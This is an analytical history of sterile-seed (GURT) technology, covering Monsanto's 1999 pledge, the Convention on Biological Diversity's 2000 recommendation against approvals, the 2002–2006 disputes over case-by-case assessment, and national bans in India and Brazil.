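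The second promise covered all other gene-protection technologies. Monsanto would make no decision to sell one until "a full airing of the issues" was complete and it had responded publicly. This renewed the April pledge. Shapiro disclosed that Monsanto held patents on methods that did not sterilise seed, and had studied one that would switch off only the added gene. The company was not spending money on these methods at the time, but he did not rule them out.

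He promised nothing about research, field trials or patents. Monsanto gave up selling sterile seed but kept the right to develop it, much as an AI company might promise not to release a model while remaining free to train it. The press often missed this. Vidal told Guardian readers that Monsanto would no longer pursue research into the technology, and the Los Angeles Times reported a decision "not to develop the gene". The letter also set up no way to check on the company or penalise it, so the promise depended on Monsanto's reluctance to be seen breaking it. In 2006 campaigners, including crop geek (2006) in *Monsanto back track on terminator technology*, accused the company of breaking it.

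Delta and Pine Land made no promise and kept saying that it would sell sterile seed. According to ETC Group, by 2001 it was the only company that had publicly said it intended to. USDA continued to support the company, and in June 1999 a senior official, Richard Rominger, told RAFI that the department would keep the patent because it wanted the technology to be widely licensed.

Part of the reason may be that Delta and Pine Land was much less exposed than Monsanto. It sold cotton seed to farmers and was unknown to shoppers, who mostly encountered its cotton as cloth. It also stood to gain directly if farmers stopped saving seed.

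### Why Monsanto gave way

Monsanto's troubles in 1999 came mainly from Europe's rejection of modified food, not from sterile seed, which nobody was selling. By July the European Union had in effect stopped approving new modified crops, and its refusal to buy most American maize that might be modified had cost the United States hundreds of millions of dollars in exports. American maize exports to the EU reportedly fell by 96 percent in a year. One large processor announced it would pay extra for unmodified soybeans, which gave farmers a reason to stop buying Monsanto's seed. *Going slow on terminators* (1999), a report on the letter in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, said that some experts thought this was what the company feared most.

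Deutsche Bank advised its clients to sell Monsanto shares in May and again in September, when other analysts joined in. The shares lost 35 percent of their value in a year when the American market rose 30 percent. Yet the company's earnings for the first half of 1999 were 5 percent higher than a year before. Investors had lowered their expectations of Monsanto's future sales, which depended on whether the public would accept its crops.

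Monsanto could not reopen the European market by giving up sterile seed, but sterile seed was the only major complaint it could settle without affecting anything it sold. Labelling, which Conway also wanted, would have helped shoppers avoid its existing products. Giving up patents in poor countries would have weakened its control over existing seed.

The pending merger made the complaint more urgent. While Delta and Pine Land was independent, Monsanto could say that the patent belonged to somebody else, but after the purchase Monsanto would own a widely hated invention. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, adds that the controversy might scare off foreign companies that might have wanted to buy or join with Monsanto.

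Graham nevertheless puts Conway's rebuke above the other causes, and Vidal also treats it as decisive. The timing suggests a smaller role. Monsanto held out for more than three months after the speech, and Vidal reports that in July it had no intention of backing down. The fall in its shares and the second round of advice to sell came between the speech and the retreat. Conway probably had more influence on how Monsanto retreated than on whether it did. By writing to him, Shapiro could concede to a supporter of biotechnology instead of to RAFI or Greenpeace.

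### How much Monsanto gave up

A sceptic can argue from Shapiro's letter that Monsanto got good publicity while giving up nothing. Shapiro wrote that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, that the one it expected to acquire was at least five years from the market, and that it "may or may not prove workable".

RAFI disputed the point about ownership in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999), which cites a Monsanto patent of November 1997, WO 9744465. A WO number identifies a published international application, not a granted patent, so Shapiro may have been technically correct. But the application suggests that Monsanto's interest in the field predated the merger.

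Monsanto's promise gave up the option of selling sterile seeds later, although the sceptic is right that the company had no product to withdraw and could not have lost a sale before about 2004. That option was worth more to Monsanto than to almost anyone else, because it was a leading seller of the engineered traits that made sterility worth having. Its contracts and investigators could protect those traits in the United States, but not in countries with millions of smallholders. The option was also realistic, since Jefferson and colleagues expected better methods of controlling plant genes within three to seven years.

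The events of 1999 show that public pressure could make a large company renounce a product that was still some years away, when the company badly needed to placate its critics. They are weaker evidence about a product that is ready to sell, because a company gives up little by keeping such a promise unless the technology starts to work.

Monsanto's promise also did not bind Delta and Pine Land, the firm with the best claim to the technology. In December 1999, after nineteen months without antitrust clearance, Monsanto abandoned its merger with Delta and Pine Land. The patent stayed with USDA and Delta and Pine Land, and the company still intended to use it. If the companies' promises were the only obstacle to sterile seed, Delta and Pine Land was free to go ahead.

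## The treaty decision of May 2000

The governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) took up sterile seed before any company had made a promise about it. In May 1998, two months after the patent, they met in Bratislava and asked SBSTTA, their scientific advisory body, whether the technology would affect biodiversity. In the request, they cited the US patent by number and urged governments, civil society and private institutions to take a precautionary approach, according to *Agricultural Biological Diversity* (2000), a note by the treaty's secretariat. Two years later they adopted paragraph 23 of decision V/5, now widely known as the moratorium.

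### The expert paper

In July 1998 the secretariat invited governments and organisations to send information about the technology's consequences, and none did. In December it decided to commission a paper, which Richard Jefferson and four colleagues wrote. Reviewers from 17 countries read the draft, as did the seed industry's federation and GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers.

Jefferson and colleagues mainly showed how little anyone could know about the impacts of GURTs, because no working one existed to examine. They called their own assessment "necessarily superficial" and thought that guessing at probabilities would not help. They wanted studies of each crop and region, then field experiments with published results, before any seed was sold. They were not sure that a global rule was needed. A government that wanted to keep out sterile seed could use existing laws, such as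 plant quarantine rules or the official list of varieties that may be sold. Antitrust law might work best, because it would preserve the competing seed that gives farmers a choice.

One of their objections did not depend on missing data. It was that seed sterility would give a company stronger protection than any legislature had granted. A patent covers only a new invention and lasts about twenty years, and most laws on plant varieties let farmers replant what they grow. Sterility does not expire, can be added to old varieties as well as new ones, and prevents every farmer from replanting.

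The secretariat attached a draft recommendation with eight points, all of them requests for studies, reports or a review of national rules. It did not ask governments to withhold approval. Government delegates, not the experts, added the halt on approvals when SBSTTA met in Montreal from 21 to 25 June 1999.

### Who argued for what in Montreal

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks, reported in its *Summary report, 21–30 June 1999* that Norway and a number of other countries proposed an international moratorium on field tests and sale. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, wrote that scientists from Africa and from much of Asia and Latin America supported Norway. The United States wanted more study and, with Australia, argued that SBSTTA was the wrong body to call for a moratorium.

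The American objection had some merit, because whether to halt a technology is a political question as well as a scientific one. Some delegates complained in the corridors that SBSTTA was straying into political decisions. But SBSTTA could only advise, and the full conference would decide the following year.

Canada and Germany proposed compromises. Canada proposed that parties should not approve GURTs until after further scientific assessment, and Germany proposed that they should not approve use in the field until someone had demonstrated the technology's viability. Under the final wording, governments likewise withhold approval until somebody meets a condition. Delegates also accepted an amended British proposal, which called for further assessments and added a separate passage on national moratoria.

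That passage, in the preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *SBSTTA 4 Recommendation IV/5*, recognises that any government may, subject to its own laws, impose a domestic moratorium on field tests and commercial use, "having regard to Article 22". Article 22 preserves most rights and duties under other international agreements, including trade agreements. RAFI therefore complained that SBSTTA had restricted countries' right to ban the seed by linking bans to trade sanctions.

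The risk of sanctions was real, since the experts had also warned that a ban should be consistent with world trade rules. But countries that had signed those rules were already bound by them, so the passage added no obligations. It gave them no new right either, because a government could already prohibit a crop, but it did offer political cover for doing so.

Even so, the delegates disputed the passage to the end. New Zealand wanted it to mention only "uncontained" field testing, which would have left contained trials outside any moratorium. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 25 June 1999* (1999), Norway, India, Germany and four others refused, and New Zealand settled for having its reservation noted in the minutes. Australia also had a reservation noted, because it considered the references to food security, health and socio-economic effects in the recommendation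 on approvals to be outside SBSTTA's mandate. The United States stated for the record that it could not join "any implicit call for a moratorium".

### Adoption in Nairobi

Eleven months later the parties met in Nairobi. Kenya, the Philippines, India, Tanzania and Malawi called for a complete ban on Terminator, according to *Despite Mounting Opposition from Southern nations* (2000), a release by ETC Group, then called RAFI. A coalition of campaign groups called for the same ban and for a moratorium on all GURTs until independent studies had examined them, including their possible military uses. Monsanto and the seed and biotechnology trade associations sent observers, but Delta and Pine Land is not on the attendance list.

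Elzbieta Martyniuk of Poland chaired the contact group, a small negotiating group that did the detailed work. Its core members included India, Ethiopia and Uganda as well as large farm exporters such as Argentina, Australia, Brazil and Canada. According to the CBD's official report, the group's first draft covered farm biodiversity and left GURTs for separate treatment. After a discussion on 23 May, the delegates sent the draft back so that the group could combine the two subjects. The parties adopted the combined text on 26 May, the last day of the meeting. The recommendation on sterile seed is therefore in the same decision as an initiative to protect pollinating insects.

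GRAIN's *Sprouting Up* (2000) reports that people expected both supporters and opponents of the technology to try to change SBSTTA's wording, but that no changes came. Paragraph 23 differs from the Montreal version only by a comma and the "s" that turns "Recommend" into "Recommends". Each side probably knew that it could block the other's amendments and that reopening the compromise might mean losing it. The exporters also gave up little by agreeing, since the experts expected no product for years.

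The parties did not carry over SBSTTA's passage on national moratoria into Decision V/5, which just urges governments to assess whether they need national rules. RAFI's release describes the passage as part of what the parties approved, but it appears only in SBSTTA's preamble.

### Paragraph 23, clause by clause

The paragraph begins with "Recommends", so a government that approves a field test against this advice does not break the treaty by that alone.

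The parties then give their reason, "the current absence of reliable data". They found that nobody could assess the risks, and the word "current" suggests that they expected this to change. They did not find that sterile seed is dangerous, or that it violates a right of farmers to replant. A halt justified by missing data gets harder to defend as data arrive. RAFI's main objection, about who controls seed, does not depend on those data.

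The next phrase is "in accordance with the precautionary approach". In the treaty's preamble, this means that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against a threat of significant loss of biodiversity. Strictly, the approach applies only where there is such a threat. The experts thought sterility genes unlikely to do serious harm by spreading through pollen. They worried more that successful commercial varieties would displace local ones, but this depended on how many farmers bought the seed, which they could not predict. The parties therefore went a little further than the preamble and treated the lack of data as enough reason to withhold approval. That is open to criticism as a general principle, though in this case waiting did almost no harm.

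The phrase "products incorporating such technologies" covers both V-GURTs and T-GURTs, even though SBSTTA had recognised that the two could have "significantly different impacts". It does not cover laboratory research, greenhouse research or patents.

Under the decision, these products "should not be approved by Parties". This advice is addressed to governments and affects companies only where they need approval. SBSTTA had noted that many countries had no rules for such new technologies.

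The parties set a separate condition for each kind of approval:

| | Field testing | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist first | "Appropriate scientific data" that can justify the test | "Authorized and strictly controlled" assessments, carried out transparently |
| What it must cover | Not specified | Ecological and socio-economic impacts, and any harm to biodiversity, food security and human health |
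| Further requirement | None | Someone must have validated the conditions for "safe and beneficial use" |
| Where the evidence could come from | Laboratories and greenhouses | Field trials, and studies of farms and seed markets |

The last row is an inference from the other three. Paragraph 23 doesn't entirely block the experiments that would produce the missing data, though a common complaint about rules of this kind is that they do. Greenhouse results could justify a small field trial, and the trial could inform the assessment for sale. The socio-economic effects are harder to assess, because it is difficult to measure what sterile seed does to poor farmers before any of them have planted it. A regulator would have to rely on forecasts or on comparisons with hybrid crops.

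"Beneficial" sets the strictest requirement in the paragraph. A company could show that its seed harmed no one and still fail that requirement if the only benefit was to its own sales.

### The burden of proof

Under paragraph 23 the default is refusal, and only evidence can change it, whereas in many areas of law a product may be sold until somebody shows that it does harm. The parties did not say who must supply the evidence, but in practice it has to be whoever wants the approval, since nobody else loses anything by waiting.

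They also did not say who decides when the evidence is good enough. If a company had applied to a member government in 2004 to plant half a hectare of sterile soybeans, with greenhouse results showing that 99 percent of the harvested seed was dead, paragraph 23 would not have settled whether those results were "appropriate scientific data", because it contains no threshold. The natural reading is that the government would have judged for itself, because the recommendation is about its own approvals. It could have accepted the figures and allowed the trial, or cited paragraph 23 and refused, and no treaty body could have overruled the decision or heard an appeal from the company.

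Leaving out a judge and a date probably helped the two sides agree. Norway's side wanted a moratorium, and the American and Australian side did not. Because the conditions were open, Norway's side could expect that no company would meet them soon, while the other side could point to a route to market. Naming a judge would have forced them to settle which side was right, and they had no pressing reason to do that when a product was at least five years away.

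Because paragraph 23 has no end date, it stays in place until governments agree to change it, and under the CBD's consensus practice one objection is enough to block a change. A two-year moratorium would have ended unless they agreed to renew it.

### Legal force, and the absence of the United States

CBD decision V/5 provides for no inspectors or penalties. It does not require a government to tell the others that it has approved a GURT, though it encourages governments to share scientific assessments through the treaty's information exchange. A government that ignored the decision would face only criticism, at home and at the next conference.

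The United States was not a party to the treaty, so even that much did not apply to it. Its delegates spoke in the Nairobi working group as observers but had no part in the decision. American regulators could have approved a field trial in Mississippi, where Delta and Pine Land was based, the day after the meeting closed without breaking any agreement their government had made.

This gap mattered less than it might seem, because the patent's owners wanted to sell in markets abroad. Most of those markets were in countries that had joined the treaty, which had 175 parties by mid-1999. Delta and Pine Land could still seek approval for sterile seed at home, but in the countries where it expected the biggest effects, it would have to ask governments that had just advised one another to refuse.

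### How a recommendation came to be treated as a ban

Nobody at the time called the text a ban. *Traitor Resolutions?* (1999), which RAFI released during the Montreal talks, presented the expert paper as showing that GURTs were a threat, a firmer conclusion than the experts had drawn. When SBSTTA then declined to call for a moratorium, RAFI said SBSTTA had given a "green light" to commercialisation. The Americans disowned the same recommendation because they thought it was too close to a moratorium.

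After Nairobi, RAFI's headline was that delegates had failed to ban Terminator. It blamed a minority of northern delegates for defying "most of the world's nations", though it named only five countries that wanted a ban. One of its staff, Silvia Ribeiro, did call the recommendation significant for drawing attention to possible harm. GRAIN, which shared most of RAFI's aims, described the wording as relatively strong. GRAIN's judgement looks better in hindsight, because RAFI was comparing the text with the ban it had wanted and gave too little weight to the fact that the text made refusal the default, with no end date.

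The word "moratorium" came into use within months. Entwistle (2000) wrote in *Convention on Biological Diversity, CoP V*, a conference report for the conservation journal Oryx, that the parties had "called for a moratorium on commercial use and field-based trials" ahead of scientific assessments. The word is defensible shorthand, since a moratorium is a suspension that lasts until something happens, which is roughly what paragraph 23 describes. But it hides the fact that the parties only recommended the suspension, and readers who see it without the conditions can easily mistake it for a prohibition. The Convention on Biological Diversity's secretariat has been more careful, and its web page, *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, reproduces the recommendation without using the word.

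The wording also suited officials who preferred to refuse a GURT, because they could cite a decision that every party had accepted. A regulator who wanted to approve one would have to argue in public that the data were now reliable and the seed beneficial. As long as nobody produced the data, the practical result was the same as under a ban.

Campaigners had reason to change how they described the text. Once they had failed to get a ban, they benefited from making the text sound as strong as possible, because a government would find it more embarrassing to break a UN moratorium than to depart from a recommendation. RAFI had once reported the text as a failure, but by the time the parties reaffirmed it in 2006, RAFI's successor was defending it as a moratorium.

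Supporters of the technology read the decision the other way. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, argues in *Pocket K No. 21* that CBD bodies repeatedly rejected a moratorium and that the recommendation allows case-by-case assessment. ISAAA is right that Norway's proposal failed, and paragraph 23 does not stop a government from judging an application on its own evidence. But the parties based the recommendation on a lack of data about the technologies as a class, which suggests that good results for one product might not be enough. SBSTTA's preamble mentions assessing GURTs "on a case-by-case basis", but the parties left that phrase out of the decision, and some governments tried to add it a few years later.

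## The attempt to allow case-by-case approval, 2001–2006

The parties next met in The Hague in April 2002. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decision COP VI/5*, they reaffirmed paragraph 23 and set up an expert group to study how GURTs might affect smallholders and indigenous communities. They wanted experts from those communities to take part, and asked the group to report to SBSTTA and to a working group on Article 8(j), the part of the treaty on traditional knowledge. The group's report started a dispute, which lasted until 2006, over whether governments should keep refusing GURTs as a class or judge each one separately.

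### The expert group of 2003

Twenty-three experts met in Montreal from 19 to 21 February 2003 under the Convention on Biological Diversity. According to the convention's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group Meeting* (2003), they came from ten governments (including Uganda, Colombia, Australia, Canada and the United States), from public agencies such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and from seven non-governmental organisations, three of which represented indigenous peoples. ETC Group took part, and Collins and Krueger, who wrote the industry's paper on smallholders, represented the seed and biotechnology trade associations.

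The secretariat had asked for views beforehand but received only eleven replies, and only one, Canada's, came from a party to the treaty. With so little to work from, the experts listed what might happen and warned that nobody had proven any of it.

The most concrete danger on the list is that smallholders could lose a whole harvest by planting grain from a V-GURT crop. When they run out of seed, they often plant food grain bought at market or handed out as aid. Shared harvesting machines could also mix sterile grain into a farmer's own seed. The experts also considered that someone might cause crop failures on purpose to make farmers dependent.

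On the other side, they accepted that sterility might keep modified genes out of local varieties, that T-GURTs could give farmers a choice of traits to switch on, and that companies might start breeding crops they had neglected. But they thought that if people came to trust sterility to contain modified genes, farmers might plant more modified crops overall, and researchers might stop looking for other ways to do so.

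The experts could think of no benefit under seven of the list's eleven headings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the parties had asked about the farmers who stood to gain least, and some headings, such as intentional misuse, could hardly have included a benefit.

Most of the experts wanted the parties to reaffirm paragraph 23, and to recommend that governments consider "regulatory frameworks not to approve GURTs" for field tests or sale. Collins, Krueger and the American government's expert, N. Ragsdale, opposed both recommendations and thought the group had left out important benefits.

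The second recommendation went further than paragraph 23. The experts justified it by the current lack of data, but they named no test that a product could pass. They also dropped a clause when quoting paragraph 23, the one that allows a field trial once scientific data can justify it, so their version holds field trials to the much stricter conditions for sale. This was probably a copying error, but anyone relying on their version would have thought the existing halt was stricter than it was.

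### Canada's instructions in Bangkok

SBSTTA took up the experts' report in Bangkok in February 2005. On the first day, ETC Group published *Canadian Government to Unleash Terminator Bombshell at UN Meeting* (2005), which included the full text of what the group described as the Canadian delegation's confidential instructions. Vidal's *Canada backs terminator seed* (2005) reported that the Guardian had also seen leaked documents.

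The experts had proposed rules "not to approve" GURTs. Canada's delegates were to propose rules "to allow for the evaluation" of new varieties, including GURTs. Regulators would then decide on trials and sales by assessing environmental risk and safety. If the delegates could not get these changes or another result that met Canada's concern over a de facto moratorium, they were to block consensus.

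ETC Group told the press that Canada would insist on governments accepting the field testing and sale of Terminator seed. Stephen Yarrow, a Canadian regulator, called this a gross distortion in The Western Producer's *Terminator gene ban thwarted* (2005). He was partly right, because a regulator who evaluates a variety may still refuse it. But he understated Canada's objection when he said it was content with the wording of 2000 and opposed only the experts' "ban". The officials who wrote the instructions said their concern was the moratorium itself. Their proposed wording also left out food security and farmers' livelihoods, which must be assessed before any sale under paragraph 23.

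ETC Group's research director, Hope Shand, warned that the moratorium would be in jeopardy if Canada blocked a decision. This was also wrong, because paragraph 23 has no end date and a deadlock would have left it unchanged.

African countries, Austria, Switzerland, Peru and the Philippines objected strongly to Canada's proposal, according to GMWatch's *Bad seed Canada mouthpiece for Monsanto* (2005). Canada, Australia and New Zealand concentrated on discrediting the experts' report. They argued that it was not a consensus document because the co-chairs had prepared it and the members had not reviewed it afterwards, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 February 2005* (2005). That argument is hard to reconcile with the report, which includes objections that members raised after the meeting. Canada had a stronger case when it complained that the co-chairs had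 mentioned the dissent in the body of the report but not beside the recommendations.

SBSTTA recorded that it could not agree on the report and advised the parties to reaffirm the 2000 decision. Its text contained nothing about judging GURTs case by case.

### The bargain in Granada

The Article 8(j) working group met in Granada, Spain, from 23 to 27 January 2006. According to ETC Group's account in *CBD's Terminator Technology moratorium reaffirmed, but weakened* (Third World Network, 2006), the African Group, Egypt and the Philippines spoke of the need for national bans. Norway, Pakistan, Kenya and the European Union defended the existing moratorium, and India and Brazil cited their own laws against sterile seed. Australia led the other side, with support from Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which was not a party to the treaty.

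Some of the dispute was over single words. Australia wanted the parties to "note" or "recall" the 2000 decision instead of reaffirming it, but failed. The Philippines wanted governments to help farmers "implement" the decision in their own communities. Australia objected that nobody could implement it locally, and the EU persuaded both sides to accept "application" instead.

Australia also wanted to remove a reference to the precautionary approach. Third World Network's *Update on the Granada Meeting* (2006) reports that Australia gave up this demand in return for new wording in paragraph 2(b). That paragraph invited governments and organisations to do further research on GURTs, "including on a case by case risk assessment basis". A footnote added that this referred to "different variations within different categories" of the technology. When the Philippines asked what the footnote meant,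 Australia replied that it was "to enable greater clarity". Norway had grave concerns but accepted the footnote, and so did Uganda.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 January 2006* (2006) called the situation "almost unchanged", while Shand called the new reference "shocking and extremely damaging".

### Why three words mattered

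The campaigners were thinking about how governments would use paragraph 2(b), although its literal wording was about research and did not advise anyone to approve anything. Regulators ordinarily license modified crops through case-by-case risk assessment, and research into a plant's ecological effects eventually leads to a field trial. A government that wanted to permit a trial could have cited the newer wording against the older. ECO (2006), a newsletter that campaign groups handed out in Curitiba, warned that patent-holders would claim the treaty's tacit approval.

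Paragraph 23 lets regulators refuse any GURT for lack of data, without finding anything wrong with the plant. Under ordinary licensing, they would need a specific objection to each plant. The difference was one of degree, because paragraph 23 already let each government decide when the data were good enough. But ordinary licensing would have shifted the burden of justification from officials who wanted to approve a GURT to those who wanted to refuse one.

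Licensing each variety separately can also miss their combined effect. In *Working group of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity rejects proposal* (Ogodo and Sawahel, 2006), Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch UK argued that sterile seed might look safe in a small trial and still threaten food security once it became widespread. To take invented figures, suppose ten companies each apply to sell a sterile wheat variety that would take 8 percent of a country's seed market. Any one approval would leave farmers with plenty of fertile seed, but all ten together would make 80 percent of the supply sterile. A regulator could keep a running total, but the phrase did not require it.

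Krueger, speaking for Monsanto, replied that an assessment could cover traditional farming and knowledge as well as health and the environment. That is true, and paragraph 2(b) did mention social and cultural effects. Canada's draft of the year before did not mention them, which suggests that at least one supporter of case-by-case approval would have left them out of its assessments. Assessment would also have been difficult in practice because, as a delegate from the Federation of German Scientists pointed out in Granada, most governments had no biosafety rules with which to judge a case.

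### The case for gene switches

The supporters mainly argued that GURTs could contain modified crops. Yarrow thought GURTs might be "the golden dream" for controlling these crops, especially those engineered to produce drugs or industrial chemicals, which people don't want in their food. Tilahun Zeweldu, a biotechnology adviser to a farm programme in Uganda, thought it too early for sterile food crops but would have supported sterility in crops grown for vaccines, drugs or biofuels.

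Crops engineered to produce drugs were the supporters' best example. Hardly any smallholder saves seed from a drug crop, so the main objection to sterility barely applies, and a moratorium on all sterile-seed technologies blocks a use that might do some good. But drug crops also need the most reliable sterility, because a few escaped plants could put a drug into food. The experts of 2003 thought that sterility would help to protect traditional varieties only if it worked 100 percent of the time, and nobody had demonstrated a system that came close.

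Industry representatives added that many GURTs let farmers save seed. They were describing T-GURTs, and their complaint about the breadth of paragraph 23 was reasonable. The experts answered that farmers would then depend on the company for the chemical that turns the trait on.

ETC Group, which opposed sterile seed, estimated that it would add $276 million a year to the cost of growing soybeans in Argentina and $191 million to the cost of wheat in Pakistan (Osava, 2006, *Terminator Seeds Suffer Defeat at Global Conference*). Costs on that scale would arise only if farmers ended up without good fertile varieties. Some activists made much stronger claims. One told Osava that the technology obviously threatened all life on earth, so field tests of it were as unnecessary as field tests of torture. Jefferson and colleagues had given good reasons in 1999 to think it posed no such threat.

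The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity, which represents indigenous groups at the treaty's meetings, rejected case-by-case assessment as a violation of human and indigenous rights. No trial result could resolve that objection, but paragraph 23 is not based on any such right.

### Monsanto narrows its promise

In his 1999 letter, Shapiro ruled out selling sterile seed of any crop. In its 2005 Pledge Report, a review of its public commitments, Monsanto described that promise as applying to sterile seed in food crops. It also declined to rule out using such technologies in future, and said it would study their risks and benefits case by case. Campaigners publicised the change in February 2006, a month before the parties met.

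The new wording left out non-food crops, the most important of which was cotton. (People eat cottonseed oil, but farmers grow cotton for its fibre.) Cotton was Delta and Pine Land's main business, and the inventors had worked out the sterility system for that crop, so the exception covered the most likely first product.

ETC Group also accused Monsanto and Syngenta of lobbying aggressively in Granada despite their pledges. Monsanto's promise covered only sales, so lobbying did not break it. The lobbying also does not prove that the company wanted to sell sterile seed, because paragraph 23 also restricts T-GURTs, which Shapiro had kept as an option.

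### The Ban Terminator campaign

By September 2005 ETC Group and its allies were running the Ban Terminator Campaign, with Lucy Sharratt in Ottawa as its contact. One of its first tasks was to gather evidence that the experts had lacked. In *Action Needed to Stop Terminator Seeds* (2005), an alert carried by GMWatch, the campaign and the Indigenous Peoples Council on Biocolonialism asked farmers and indigenous communities to tell the treaty's secretariat how sterile seed would affect their food, customs and rituals. Elders could send tape recordings. The alert said the experts of 2003 had found that the harms of GURTs "far outweigh" the benefits, but they had only listed the harms and benefits without weighing them.

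Protesters took to the streets in Granada and in much larger numbers in Curitiba, Brazil, where the parties met from 20 to 31 March 2006. Thousands of peasant farmers, many from Brazil's Landless Workers Movement, demonstrated outside the meeting. On 23 March women from Vía Campesina, an international small farmers' movement, held a silent protest inside, according to The Philippine Star's *UN body upholds moratorium on suicide seeds* (2006). Elsewhere in the state, close to 1,000 activists had occupied a Syngenta site that was testing modified soybeans, not sterile seed. A coalition of campaign groups gave Australia, Canada and New Zealand an "evil axis" prize.

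The protests in Curitiba probably did not decide the outcome, because most governments already opposed the new wording when they arrived. The year of campaigning before the meeting may have had more influence. Down To Earth's *Terminator technology* (2006) reports that word had spread that seed companies were trying to slip text into a resolution, and that developing countries came ready to fight it.

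### Curitiba

The debate on 23 March was shorter than people expected. Malaysia, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked to delete paragraph 2(b), and Argentina and Norway agreed. The head of Uruguay's delegation said the Latin American and Caribbean countries had a common position against case-by-case assessment. The European Parliament had backed the restrictions by 419 votes to 15.

Sources differ about which governments were on the other side. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006) names New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland as supporters of the phrase, as does Down To Earth. Campaigners named Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as did Osava, and Ogodo and Sawahel. The lists may differ because the Bulletin was recording who spoke in one debate, while the campaigners were naming the governments that had pushed for looser wording since Bangkok, where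 Switzerland had opposed Canada. All these sources name Australia and New Zealand. Canada's part is well documented for Bangkok and Granada but less so for Curitiba.

Matthew Jebb of Ireland, who chaired the debate, pointed out that the parties could adopt SBSTTA's text from Bangkok instead. A small group met on 24 March and agreed to do so, which removed the three words. The full conference adopted the result on 31 March.

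The consensus rule had helped Australia in Granada but worked against it in Curitiba. In Granada, the other governments wanted Australia to accept a clean reference to the precautionary approach, and they could trade for it because the parties would make the final decision two months later. In Curitiba, they needed nothing from Australia. If the talks had failed, paragraph 23 would have remained unchanged, and Australia could not add a phrase without everyone's agreement.

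### Decision VIII/23, section C

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–31 March 2006* (2006), the parties reaffirmed in section C of the decision what they had decided in 2000. They encouraged governments and others to respect traditional knowledge and farmers' rights to preserve seed, to continue research on the impacts of GURTs "within the mandate of Decision V/5", and to publish the results. The phrase about the mandate was new, and it ruled out the argument that a call for research might override the advice against field tests. The parties also invited the governing body of the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources, a separate agreement on crop diversity, to examine the effects on smallholders, breeders and indigenous communities.

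They added no prohibition, deadline or penalty, so the legal position was the same as in 2000. Even so, the Bulletin described the outcome as reaffirming a "ban" on field testing, and ETC Group's *UN upholds Moratorium on Terminator Seed Technology* (2006) announced that governments had upheld the moratorium unanimously. The decision was indeed unanimous, since Australia, Canada and New Zealand had joined the consensus.

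The opponents gave up some of what they had won in Granada when they went back to the Bangkok text. The working group had wanted governments to respect a right to use, save and exchange farm-saved seed, and had asked the World Intellectual Property Organization to study GURT patents. The final decision has a vaguer line about preserving seed and no patent study. It also does not restore the experts' proposal for national rules against approving GURTs.

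## National bans and the years without a product, 2001–2026

In Curitiba the parties left each government to decide whether to write the moratorium into national law. India and Brazil had already done so, and had cited their laws in Granada two months earlier. India's law denies a legal privilege to anyone who breeds sterile varieties, while Brazil's law allows prison sentences for doing so.

### India: no registration

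India's Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act lets a breeder register a new variety and gain the exclusive right to sell its seed. *Section 29(3) in The Protection Of Plant Varieties and Farmers’ Rights Act* (2001), reproduced on Indian Kanoon, bars registration of any variety involving a technology that is injurious to the life or health of people, animals or plants. Under an explanatory note, "any technology" includes "genetic use restriction technology and terminator technology".

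The drafting is loose enough to allow two readings. On a narrow reading, the registrar must still find that a particular GURT is injurious before refusing it. On a wider reading, Parliament has already decided that all GURTs are injurious. The wider reading is more likely, because Parliament would not have needed a note just to establish that a GURT is a technology. The note also names GURTs in general, so it covers T-GURTs. Section 18(1)(c) requires applicants to swear that their variety contains no terminator gene, but does not mention other GURTs.

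The subsection's only sanction is the loss of registration. This is a weak deterrent against sterile seed in particular, because breeders want registration to stop others from multiplying their seed, and sterility already does that. A company could have sold unregistered sterile cotton without breaching the subsection. The real barrier was India's separate biosafety rules, which require a government committee's permission before anyone releases a modified crop.

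The act was also slow to take effect. Sharma (2005), in *Farmers hail PVP & FR Act notification*, reported that Parliament passed it in 2001 but the government did not move to bring it into force until November 2005. The act was not yet in force when Purdue News named India in 2002 as the only country with a ban.

### Brazil: two to five years in prison

Brazil's biosafety law of March 2005 is much harsher. Article 6 forbids anyone to use, sell, register, patent or license GURTs (Senado Federal, *Lei nº 11.105, de 24 de março de 2005*, 2005). Article 28 punishes violations with two to five years in prison and a fine. The law sets the same prison term for cloning a human being and a shorter term of one to four years for genetically engineering a human embryo.

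The same law opened Brazil to modified crops in general. It authorised the sale of herbicide-tolerant soybean seed and assigned a commission of 27 experts to judge other modified organisms case by case. A year later in Curitiba, Latin American governments refused to accept for GURTs the case-by-case assessment that Brazil uses for ordinary modified crops.

Brazil's definition of a GURT covers modified plants that produce "sterile reproductive structures" and any genetic manipulation that uses an external chemical to switch fertility genes on or off. The ban therefore does not cover T-GURTs, such as a crop whose insect resistance depends on a chemical.

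In other ways the law goes further than paragraph 23. Read literally, it covers plants engineered to make no pollen, which breeders use to produce hybrid seed. The treaty's parties asked for more research, but the law has no stated exception for it, so a Brazilian scientist who grew a sterile plant in a greenhouse might be committing a crime.

Lombardo's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies* lists Canada as a third country with such a law. This is almost certainly a mistake. In 2007, an opposition member introduced a bill to ban V-GURTs, but it did not pass, and the government had spent the previous two years trying to loosen the treaty's wording.

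### Three attempts to loosen Brazil's ban

Brazilian politicians allied with large farmers have tried three times to change the law. According to GMWatch, Kátia Abreu, a leader of the farm lobby, made the first attempt in 2005, the year the law passed. IHU (2015), the news service of a Brazilian university institute, credits that bill to her son Irajá, but he did not enter Congress until 2011. Congress shelved the 2005 bill, and Abreu asked another deputy, Eduardo Sciarra, to introduce a new one, as ((o))eco's *Cultivo do gene terminator volta para a pauta da Câmara* reports.

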